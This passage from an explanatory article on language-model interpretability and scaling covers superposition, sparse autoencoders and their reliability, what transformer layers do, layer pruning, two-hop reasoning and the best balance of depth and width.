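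If tokens are the right features, α is near 1, and the data-based view would predict almost no benefit from width. That would favour the superposition explanation. But nobody knows the frequencies of the features inside a language model. If their α were about 1.9, the data-based view would also predict an exponent of 0.9, so the match with 0.91 isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. A better test would be to change the amount of interference, or the frequencies in the training data, and check whether the exponent changes.

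There is a similar dispute over training data and training time. According to Liu and Gore, the statistics of language predict that loss falls as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. This matches early training, but the exponent later in training is near one third. They suggest that both kinds of theory are right, at different stages. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds that the speed of learning in its toy model depends on the statistics of the data when there is no superposition, but that the exponent is about the same in every setting tested with superposition.

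### Neurons with several meanings

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are very common in language models. A neuron might respond to both French text and some unrelated kind of code, so an observer can't tell from its activity which one is present.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If the directions of two features are at right angles to each other but halfway between the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which random starting weights led one neuron to represent several features even though there were enough neurons for all of them.

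Some neurons have one clear meaning, but they may matter little. Wes Gurnee and co-authors found neurons that detect French. Shi and colleagues report that switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

People also find meaning in neurons too easily. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Tolga Bolukbasi's group showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of the language model BERT. Annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, compared with 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A convincing description of what activates a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

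### How a sparse autoencoder works

Since neurons are the wrong units, researchers train a second network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder, to look for the directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several with typical settings on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

They first ran the model on 500 million tokens of web text and collected the residual stream at layer 12, which is a vector h of 2,304 numbers for each token. An encoder turned each vector into a much longer list z of 73,728 numbers, called latents:

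z = ReLU(Uh + b)

A decoder then tried to rebuild the original vector:

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents so that most latents are zero for any one token. Some designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latents. Korznikov and colleagues tried averages of 80 to 320 active latents.

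Finally, the researcher looks at the text that activates each latent, gives the latent a description such as "legal terminology", and checks whether changing the latent alters the model's output in the expected way. The researcher hopes that the columns of D match the directions the model uses. The autoencoder has about 340 million weights and describes only one of Gemma's 26 layers.

### Choosing the autoencoder's width

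The number of latents is another width that researchers choose by experiment, because nobody knows how many features the layer has. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that mark out structures in medical images, compared autoencoders with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. The smallest gave broad, mixed features, while the largest gave narrow fragments and many dead latents, which never became active, so the researchers chose 16. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live.

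Feature splitting occurs when a wider autoencoder replaces one latent with several more specific ones. The split may reveal a real distinction, but the sparsity penalty can also produce it artificially. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B. An autoencoder with two latents activates both when A and B occur together. One with three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", is sparser because it never activates more than one, although there are still only two features. Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which the data contained two clusters but a random set of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best set of two.

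A related fault is absorption. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", because a separate latent for "short" also encoded its first letter. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the S latent wouldn't notice the gap. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces absorption to features that depend on each other. An autoencoder can keep two features separate if turning one off leaves the possible values of the other unchanged. "Starts with S" and "is the word short" don't meet this condition, because turning off "starts with S" means "is the word short" must be off too.

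An autoencoder that is too narrow instead merges features that tend to occur together. So researchers can't find the true number of features by widening the autoencoder until the reconstruction is good.

### How far to trust the recovered features

There is good evidence that sparse autoencoders find information a network has learned. Shi and colleagues describe tests on a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the position of every piece is known. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 at rebuilding the board from their latents, while those fitted to an untrained transformer scored 0.01. But simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some of the information in the transformer.

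Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the true features by using data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the k largest latents, recovered 43 per cent, and it recovered 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered the true features.

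Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 small autoencoders on artificial features that tend to occur together. Reconstruction was almost perfect in every run, but no run recovered the full set of features. The autoencoders learned mixtures that resembled neither the true features nor the merged features that, in theory, score best in a simple case with two features.

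There is no list of true features for real models, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they held part of the network at or near random values.

| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Can a language model predict when a latent is active from its description? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
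| Can a single latent detect a given concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can editing latents change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the right directions. The random versions still had some trained parts, which could make up for the random ones. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with random directions did much worse than trained ones on at least one stricter test, in which researchers used latents to control how GPT-2 chose between two names in a sentence.

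Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also change its latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30 per cent of features appeared in both runs. Shi and colleagues cite another study in which 94 per cent of latents had a close match, but that autoencoder had only 3,072 latents. They also describe evidence that the latents that reappear carry most of the useful information. A latent that appears in several runs and has a predictable effect on the output deserves more trust than one with a neat description. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples usually detects a concept chosen in advance better than either kind of latent.

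### Which features a given width will hold

Width acts as a budget that features have to share. Adam Scherlis and co-authors made this exact for toy networks. If each direction has length 1, the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets is

Cᵢ = 1 / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each member of an opposite pair gets half of one, and each feature in the pentagon gets two fifths. These fractions can never add up to more than m.

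Which features a network represents depends on the features themselves as well as on its width. In the model that Scherlis's group solved, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions, depending on how unevenly their values are distributed. Sharing also adds less to the loss when the features rarely occur together. Predicting the features of a real model would require knowing how much each possible feature lowers the loss, how often it occurs and which others occur with it. No such list exists for text, and sparse autoencoders are not yet reliable enough to provide one.

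At GPT-3's width, two random directions overlap by about 1/111. We can use this to estimate how much other active features would interfere with a direction that represented "Alice's friend is Bob", but we can't use it to determine whether GPT-3 has such a direction.

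## What the layers of a deep language model do

Width limits how many features the residual stream can hold, and depth limits how many times a model can revise them. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it revises the stream 80 times per token. Researchers have three main accounts of what a model gains from so many revisions.

### Three accounts of depth

The oldest account is that each layer builds on the results of earlier ones. Early layers might join tokens into names, middle layers might identify who is friends with whom, and late layers might infer further facts from those friendships. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) calls this compositional assembly. If this account is right, a deeper model can make inferences that a shallower one can't.

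In the second account, procedural assembly, the layers are short steps along one smooth path, like the short straight lines a computer uses to simulate a planet's orbit. Adding layers makes the steps shorter, so the steps follow the path more closely.

In the third account, ensemble averaging, many layers do similar work but make different errors, which partly cancel because every layer adds its output to the same stream.

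The accounts make different predictions:

| | Compositional assembly | Procedural assembly | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | Stop changing early | Change in every layer | Change in every layer |
| Effect of extra layers | New kinds of step | Smaller steps | Smaller steps |
| Neighbouring updates | No fixed relation | Similar directions | Mostly unrelated directions |
| Part of the loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | About 1/ℓ³ after full training | About 1/ℓ |

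Different layers of the same model could also fit different accounts.

### How much each layer adds

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for composition in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, because mathematics should require a model to combine intermediate results.

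Their simplest measure divides the length of the vector that a layer adds by the length of the stream it adds to. If the stream has a length of 50 and the layer adds a vector of length 10, the layer's contribution is 0.2. Contributions in Llama 3.1 70B were fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention showed the largest drop.

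The Pre-LN design partly explains this, since late layers have less influence on a stream that has already grown. Training could compensate by enlarging the late layers' weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. The stream's gradual growth doesn't easily explain a sudden drop, though.

Shortly before the middle of the network, layers mostly added vectors that pointed against the stream, which suggests they were erasing features. After the middle, they mostly strengthened what was already there. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition makes this interpretation less certain.

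### Skipping one layer

A layer's small contribution could still be essential to a later layer. To check, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measured how much what all later layers added changed. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that even a rare dependence would show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the final probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. The late layers therefore affect the output largely independently of each other.

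In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers near the top. The effect must decline somewhat with depth, because one position can influence a later one only through attention in a higher layer, and late layers have few layers above them. The sharp change at the middle is therefore better evidence than the low values near the end.

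In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier positions, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Its late layers also contributed more than its early ones, so not all deep transformers have a second half that contributes less.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a middle layer. A researcher applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream after that layer. For the sentence about Alice's friend, the lens could show at which layer "Bob" becomes the most likely next token.

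Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final ones by measuring how much the probabilities differed and how much the five most likely tokens overlapped. The predictions began to approach the final ones near the middle of the network, at about the layer where contributions dropped. The researchers concluded that the first half of the network gathers information and the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

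The logit lens can fail at earlier layers because the unembedding is suited only to states in the format that the last layer produces. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative trains a separate translation into that format for each layer. If the logit lens gives nonsense at layer 20, the answer may still be present there in another form.

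Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, combined the lens with other measurements on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and proposed four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers build features from the context, while the lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
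3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many neurons raise the probabilities of particular tokens, rather like voters.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove features that no longer help, and neurons that lower probabilities outnumber those that raise them.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and say the boundaries are fuzzy. Their proposal combines two of the three accounts, because each stage uses the results of the previous one and the layers within the third stage average their predictions.

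### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The altered models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy. But deleting the first layer was disastrous, and they suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one of them, which suggests that middle layers don't depend on the exact output of the layer before.

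These results show that middle layers are robust, but only in a limited sense. A model that loses 5 per cent of its accuracy is noticeably worse by the standards of developers who compare designs that differ by one per cent in loss.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from language models. For each block size, they cut out the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. They could remove up to about half of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35 per cent of the layers for Mistral 7B and 20 per cent for the Qwen models.

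Removing layers affected other measures more. Even after retraining, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with every layer removed. Accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, began to fall immediately. MMLU has four options per question, so a model can lose a lot of precision and still rank the right option first.

MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which suggested to Gromov and colleagues that mathematics performance did not fall only because errors accumulate in long answers. They concluded that shallow layers probably store much of the knowledge and that deeper layers matter more for reasoning.

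*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports even greater damage to mathematical performance. Removing layers cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on the GSM8K problems from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent. Retraining all the remaining weights on the original model's own solutions raised it to only 51.5 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the three scores were 89.4, 2.1 and 65.2 per cent.

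They then asked for the answers to 200 simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama could make the model much worse at this, even though the task required no written reasoning. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses in computer code. Summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before, except where removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general.

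These sharp, task-specific failures suggest that some layers perform particular functions that neighbouring layers can't. If every layer only contributed one more estimate to an average, deleting any one of them would do slight and similar harm on every task.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If models compose results across layers, a problem with more steps should make more use of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

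d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here l is the layer's number and eₗ is its effect on later positions. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score would be 3.

The score did not rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, or with the number of facts that had to be chained together to answer questions from MQuAKE. The MATH result is weak evidence, because a harder problem may need a longer written solution without any single token being harder to predict. The MQuAKE result doesn't have this weakness, because the number of facts each question requires is known, but Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per level.

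They also replaced the stream at individual tokens with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find out how deep into the network the model still needed each token. In a chain of arithmetic, the model needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network. If it had worked through the chain step by step, it would have used the later numbers in later layers. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts.

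Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with one map for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one. The large model therefore seemed to spread similar work over more layers. If it had done the same work first and then added new steps, layer 10 of one model should have matched layer 10 of the other.

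Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, and the test covers only this one pair of models. A map can also fit well overall while missing a rare but important computation. Still, deeper models perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the scores of 132 open models on a public leaderboard, even after allowing for width. So extra layers seem to help even when they do no new kind of work, as both procedural assembly and ensemble averaging predict.

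### Small, even steps

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. Most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees.

Each token has its own sequence of angles, and these sequences fell into two groups. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the middle layers changed the stream by similar amounts. For the other 0.4 per cent, the stream almost stopped turning at an early layer. Compositional assembly predicts early stopping for easy inputs, but the tokens that Liu and colleagues checked in this group were the first in their documents, so the model had no earlier text to draw on.

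In Pythia models, doubling the number of layers roughly halved the average angle by which each middle layer turned the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by about the same amount at every depth, so they may serve the same function in shallow and deep models.

Liu and colleagues also compared the vectors that neighbouring layers added. On a smooth path, these vectors would point in similar directions, but they had little in common. This counts against procedural assembly but doesn't rule out composition, because layers that added quite different features would also produce unrelated vectors. An angle measures only how far a layer moves the stream, so it can't show what the movement means.

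### How the loss falls with depth

To measure the effect of depth on loss, Liu and colleagues used published results for the Chinchilla models. They fitted one term each for width m, depth ℓ and the amount of training data D, plus a constant that no model can remove:

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

The fit gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly as 1/ℓ, and doubling the depth would about halve it. An exponent of 3 is far outside the margin of error.

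Liu and colleagues fitted 203 data points, leaving out the 40 with the highest losses, most of them from early in training. The fit reproduced the losses with an average error of 0.4 per cent. When they counted only the layers between the first and the last, β became 1.1 ± 0.2. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave an average β of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02. That spread is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.3, and the larger figure is the safer estimate of the uncertainty.

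The effects of depth and width are again hard to separate. Liu and colleagues also did not derive the formula, but chose it because it agreed with earlier results. The data therefore support a 1/ℓ law, but some other formulas remain possible.

### Why averaging gives 1/ℓ and a smooth path gives 1/ℓ³

Suppose that each of ℓ layers attempts the whole change that the stream needs, and the model averages their attempts. Each layer's error then counts for only 1/ℓ of its size. If the errors are independent, ℓ of them again add up to about √ℓ times the size of one. The total error is

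√ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ.

On a smooth path, each layer covers only 1/ℓ of the distance, and a straight step of that length misses the curve by about 1/ℓ². If those errors are also independent, the total is

√ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5

and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Going from 12 layers to 24 would then divide this part of the loss by eight, compared with two for averaging.

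Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning with small residual networks that had no attention. They trained "student" networks of 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network with random weights. Teacher and students had the same width, so only depth could limit the students.

When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, the stream followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent rose from about 1 early in training to close to 3 at the end. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the stream moved like a random walk, with no smooth path to imitate, and the exponent stayed near 1. These students' internal states also resembled Pythia's, with even steps that shrank as 1/ℓ and little relation between neighbouring updates.

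However, students of the smooth teacher could also show an exponent near 1 when the teacher put most of the probability on a few outputs, because they then learned slowly and hadn't finished when training stopped. The probabilities that language models learn are often sharply peaked too, and developers rarely train the models until the loss stops falling. So the exponent alone doesn't rule out procedural assembly, and the case against it depends partly on the updates being unrelated.

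The experiments distinguish smooth processes from averaging. They didn't include a teacher that built complex results out of simpler ones, so they don't show how a compositional task would look by the same measures.

### Shared error and varying error

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how averaging could arise in attention. The model had to average the labels of the two items in a text that best matched a query. Each layer made its own estimate of the answer, and the model's output was the average of these estimates.

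If eᵢ is the error of layer i, the expected squared error of the average is

loss = (1/ℓ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E(eᵢeⱼ)

where E denotes an average over many texts. The double sum has ℓ terms in which i and j are the same layer. Call their average A. It has ℓ(ℓ − 1) terms in which they are different layers, and C is the average of those. Therefore

loss = A/ℓ + C(ℓ − 1)/ℓ = C + (A − C)/ℓ

C is the shared error, which all the layers tend to make, so averaging can't remove it. A − C is the varying error, which differs between layers, so averaging partly cancels it.

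If the shared error is 0.10 and the varying error is 0.40, the loss with n layers is 0.10 + 0.40/n, which is always above 0.10. The loss is 0.20 with 4 layers, 0.15 with 8, and 0.11 with 40. Going from 4 layers to 8 lowers the loss by 0.05, while adding the next 32 lowers it by only 0.04.

The formula is true of any average, so it doesn't prove that loss falls as 1/ℓ. For loss to fall that way, both kinds of error must also settle at constant values as layers are added. Peng and colleagues found that both errors did, and the fitted exponents were close to 1. They were between 0.79 and 0.88 when the model had to average 16 items instead of two.

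The shared error arose because attention could not easily put exactly half its weight on each of two items and none on the rest. The varying error came from layers selecting items in different ways. In a comparison on 10,240 new texts, a one-layer model did slightly better than a 256-layer model on the texts the one-layer model handled best, but much worse on the hardest texts. The deep model had more methods of selecting items, and these methods failed on different texts.

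Unlike a full transformer, this model has no feed-forward parts, no information about word order and only one attention head per layer. More importantly, every layer takes the same unchanged text as input, so no layer can use another's output. Peng and colleagues built averaging into the design. Their results show how much averaging can achieve, but not that a model able to do either would learn averaging rather than composition.

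Relaxing three simplifications, one at a time, brought the model closer to a standard transformer. Loss still fell roughly as 1/ℓ when inputs and labels shared one stream, and when each layer had its own value matrix. When layers could also update the text's internal states, loss still fell with depth if the task was to average two items. With 16 items, the model reached a low loss in a few layers and further depth didn't help, because the updates let it subtract unwanted background attention. At least in this case, loss stopped following the 1/ℓ law once layers could use each other's outputs effectively.

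### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The strongest evidence for composition comes from individual inputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", but they found an internal step that represented Texas and could manipulate it. The model had looked up one fact and used the result to look up another.

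Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) showed that models can also learn longer chains, with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of this person's instructor?" Shallow layers handled the early hops and deeper layers handled the later ones. Changing the internal record of an intermediate person affected the answer, so the models were using that record. They needed a lot of training data to learn these chains.

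*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order with the logit lens. The probability of the final answer began to rise after layer 5, which suggests that the second hop took place in the upper layers. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers could decode the final answer inside the model in 71 to 86 per cent of the cases the model got right, but in only 33 to 65 per cent of those it got wrong.

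Models often fail at two-hop reasoning even when they have learned both facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests a reason. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use Hay as an input. The internal representation used to produce the name may not work for looking up the next fact. Writing the name down solves this because the name then re-enters the model as an ordinary token.

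Models learn two-hop reasoning slowly from general training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very simple two-hop question, in which the model has to find a person's birth year through someone born in the same year. Most models did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and it mostly vanished when 500 tokens of other text were present.

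### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. The figure of 99.6 per cent describes the size of the updates for tokens of web text, most of which probably don't require a chain of facts. Even when one does, the layer that adds "Texas" may turn the stream by the usual 26 degrees.

The depth score could also miss a short chain. If a second hop took three more layers in an 80-layer model, the average over all layers would barely change. The score also counts only effects on later positions, while *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that the hops were concentrated at the last position before the answer. Csordás and colleagues' negative result is therefore good evidence that models don't routinely use much more depth for harder problems, but weaker evidence against two or three successive steps.

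Liu and colleagues combine the accounts by suggesting that layers may form groups, with averaging inside each group and different jobs for different groups. They gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the landmark's name, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought back the answer, "Seattle". Two separate groups of layers mattered, one that seemed to retrieve information about the landmark and a later one that extracted the city. Such grouping would explain why a model can follow a chain from Dallas to Austin while most of its layers look interchangeable on average. It also fits the damage to arithmetic if some groups are very small.

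Researchers still disagree about what additional layers do. The comparison of the two Qwen models suggests that adding layers only spreads the same computation over more of them, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's networks used additional layers to track longer lists of rearrangements. The training data may account for the difference. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, but further training on arithmetic hardly changed how a Llama model already trained on general text used its depth.

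If this explanation is right, going from 80 to 93 layers in a model trained on ordinary text would mostly make the groups larger, and so the errors smaller, while adding few steps. Researchers could test this by training large models of several depths on the same text and counting how many hops each can make without writing out intermediate steps.

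## How the balance of depth and width affects the loss

If many layers do similar work, models of quite different depths should reach similar losses. Kaplan and colleagues found this in 2020 in the best-known early experiment on shape, which compared transformers of many shapes with roughly the same number of parameters, N. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, although their aspect ratios are 715 and 33. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme shapes departed clearly from the common trend. GPT-3's designers relied on this evidence.

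A model whose loss is 3 per cent higher would need nearly 50 per cent more parameters to make up the difference, according to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. In that law, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N lowers the loss by only 5 per cent. At this size, the law predicts a loss near 2.3 nats, so the difference could be as large as 0.07 nats.

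### Small models and other measures

Later studies found larger effects, partly because they measured other things. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Yi Tay's group, which found that the relative importance of depth and width differs between tasks. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Jackson Petty's group that held N fixed, tested both language modelling and compositional generalisation (handling new combinations of familiar parts), and found diminishing returns from depth. The same paper also cites Gemstones, a suite of models that Sean McLeish's group released in 2025, as evidence that the recommendations drawn from a scaling law depend on the architectures and training choices used to derive it.

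In *MobileLLM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the best combination of depth and width for models small enough to run on a phone. They trained nine models with about 125 million parameters and ten with about 350 million, and averaged each model's scores on eight tests of common-sense reasoning. The table shows four of the smaller models, with each model's average score and its score on HellaSwag, one of the eight tests.

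| Depth | Width | Total parameters | Parameters outside the embeddings | Average score | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 163 million | 81 million | 43.3 | 32.9 |
| 12 | 768 | 134 million | 85 million | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| 30 | 512 | 135 million | 102 million | 44.8 | 36.5 |
| 62 | 384 | 134 million | 110 million | 44.7 | 36.2 |

Most earlier models of this size had 12 layers, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues concluded that 30 or more would be significantly better. At the larger size, the average was 49.1 with 12 layers, 49.8 with 32 and 49.5 with 66.

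Part of this advantage comes from including embeddings in the parameter count. Each model has two embedding matrices with about 32,000 rows each, and their size grows with the width. The narrower 30-layer model therefore has 20 per cent more parameters in its layers than the 12-layer one. Kaplan and colleagues had found that counting embeddings makes depth look more important than it is. The comparison therefore doesn't show that depth helps more than width when the number of parameters in the layers is fixed. The deeper shape may still be the better choice for a phone with little memory, where total size is the right measure.

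The averages are also noisy. Most of the 0.9-point difference between 12 and 30 layers comes from one test, OpenBookQA, on which the 12-layer model scored 31.5 and the 30-layer model scored 37.5. An 8-layer model also scored 37.5. Changing the number of attention heads in that 8-layer model from 14 to 16 raised its average from 43.0 to 44.6, a larger gain than going from 12 to 30 layers. HellaSwag scores are steadier, mostly rising up to 24 or 30 layers and then leveling off.

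Very shallow models did clearly worse on factual questions. On TriviaQA, with one worked example in the prompt, the larger models scored 5.6 with 5 layers, 11.7 with 12 layers and 13.0 with 46. So there is good evidence that 5 layers are too few, but only modest evidence that 30 are better than 12.

### Deriving the best aspect ratio

A formula for the best shape needs separate terms for width and depth. Liu and Gore use

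loss = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The first term comes from interference between features in superposition, and the second from averaging over layers. The coefficients c_m, c_ℓ and c_D set the size of each term.

Because N is about 12m²ℓ, holding N fixed means holding m²ℓ fixed. A designer who makes the model 1 per cent wider must then give up about 2 per cent of its layers. The width term falls by 1 per cent and the depth term rises by 2 per cent. Widening therefore lowers the loss as long as the width term is more than twice the depth term, and the best shape is the one at which it is exactly twice as large:

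c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, so m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

If m²ℓ is fixed at K, then ℓ = K/m², and the two terms add up to c_m/m + c_ℓm²/K. Setting the derivative of this sum with respect to m to zero also gives the condition above.

For the Chinchilla models, Liu and Gore estimated c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98 from 235 published results. The best aspect ratio is then 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64. This ratio doesn't depend on N, so depth and width should increase by the same factor in larger models.

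### A flat optimum

The formula also gives the cost of missing the best ratio. Let r be a model's aspect ratio divided by the best one. At fixed N, width is proportional to r^(1/3) and depth to r^(−2/3). At the optimum, the width term makes up two thirds of the size-dependent loss and the depth term one third. Changing the ratio therefore multiplies the size-dependent loss by

(2/3)r^(−1/3) + (1/3)r^(2/3)

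This is 1.058 at r = 2 and 1.050 at r = ½. Doubling or halving the aspect ratio adds only 5 to 6 per cent because the decrease in one term offsets most of the increase in the other.

GPT-3 has an aspect ratio of 128, about twice the best value for the Chinchilla models. The table applies the Chinchilla coefficients to GPT-3 and to three hypothetical networks with the same N. GPT-3 is larger than any of the Chinchilla models, so these figures are extrapolations.

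| Shape | Aspect ratio | Width term (nats) | Depth term (nats) | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 layers, width 9,770 (the optimum) | 64 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| 96 layers, width 12,288 (GPT-3) | 128 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 384 layers, width 6,144 | 16 | 0.062 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 24 layers, width 24,576 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.124 | 0.140 |

On these figures, a designer could add dozens of layers to GPT-3, or remove dozens, and change the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. That explains why many shapes work about equally well and why developers can choose among them to suit their hardware. It also fits Kaplan and colleagues' impression that shape has little effect.

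A small reduction in loss can still require many more parameters. At a fixed aspect ratio, the size-dependent loss falls only as 1/N^(1/3), so offsetting the 6 per cent that GPT-3's shape adds to it would take about 18 per cent more parameters. If the formula holds at this size, a model with the best shape would match GPT-3 with about 147 billion parameters.

Liu and Gore report that aspect ratios from about 20 to 180 add less than 5 per cent to the reducible loss (everything above L₀) of a model that makes the best use of its training computation. Half of that loss comes from limited training, so 5 per cent of it is 10 per cent of the part that depends on model size. The formula above gives a slightly narrower range, from about 24 to 158. The released models discussed earlier have ratios from 56 to 130, inside both ranges, although most are mixtures of experts, for which 12m²ℓ doesn't give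 the size.

Far from the optimum, the measured penalty seems to be smaller than the formula predicts. For Kaplan and colleagues' two shapes, the formula with the Chinchilla coefficients predicts a loss 0.29 nats lower for the deeper model, but the measured difference was at most about 0.07. For Dey and colleagues' models, it predicts a loss 0.19 nats higher with 179 layers than with 32, but the difference was only 0.044 when they used CompleteP, their rule for adjusting the training settings to depth. Differences in training data may explain some of these discrepancies. Liu and Gore also expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, and six layers may be too few for it to apply.

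### Where the 64 comes from

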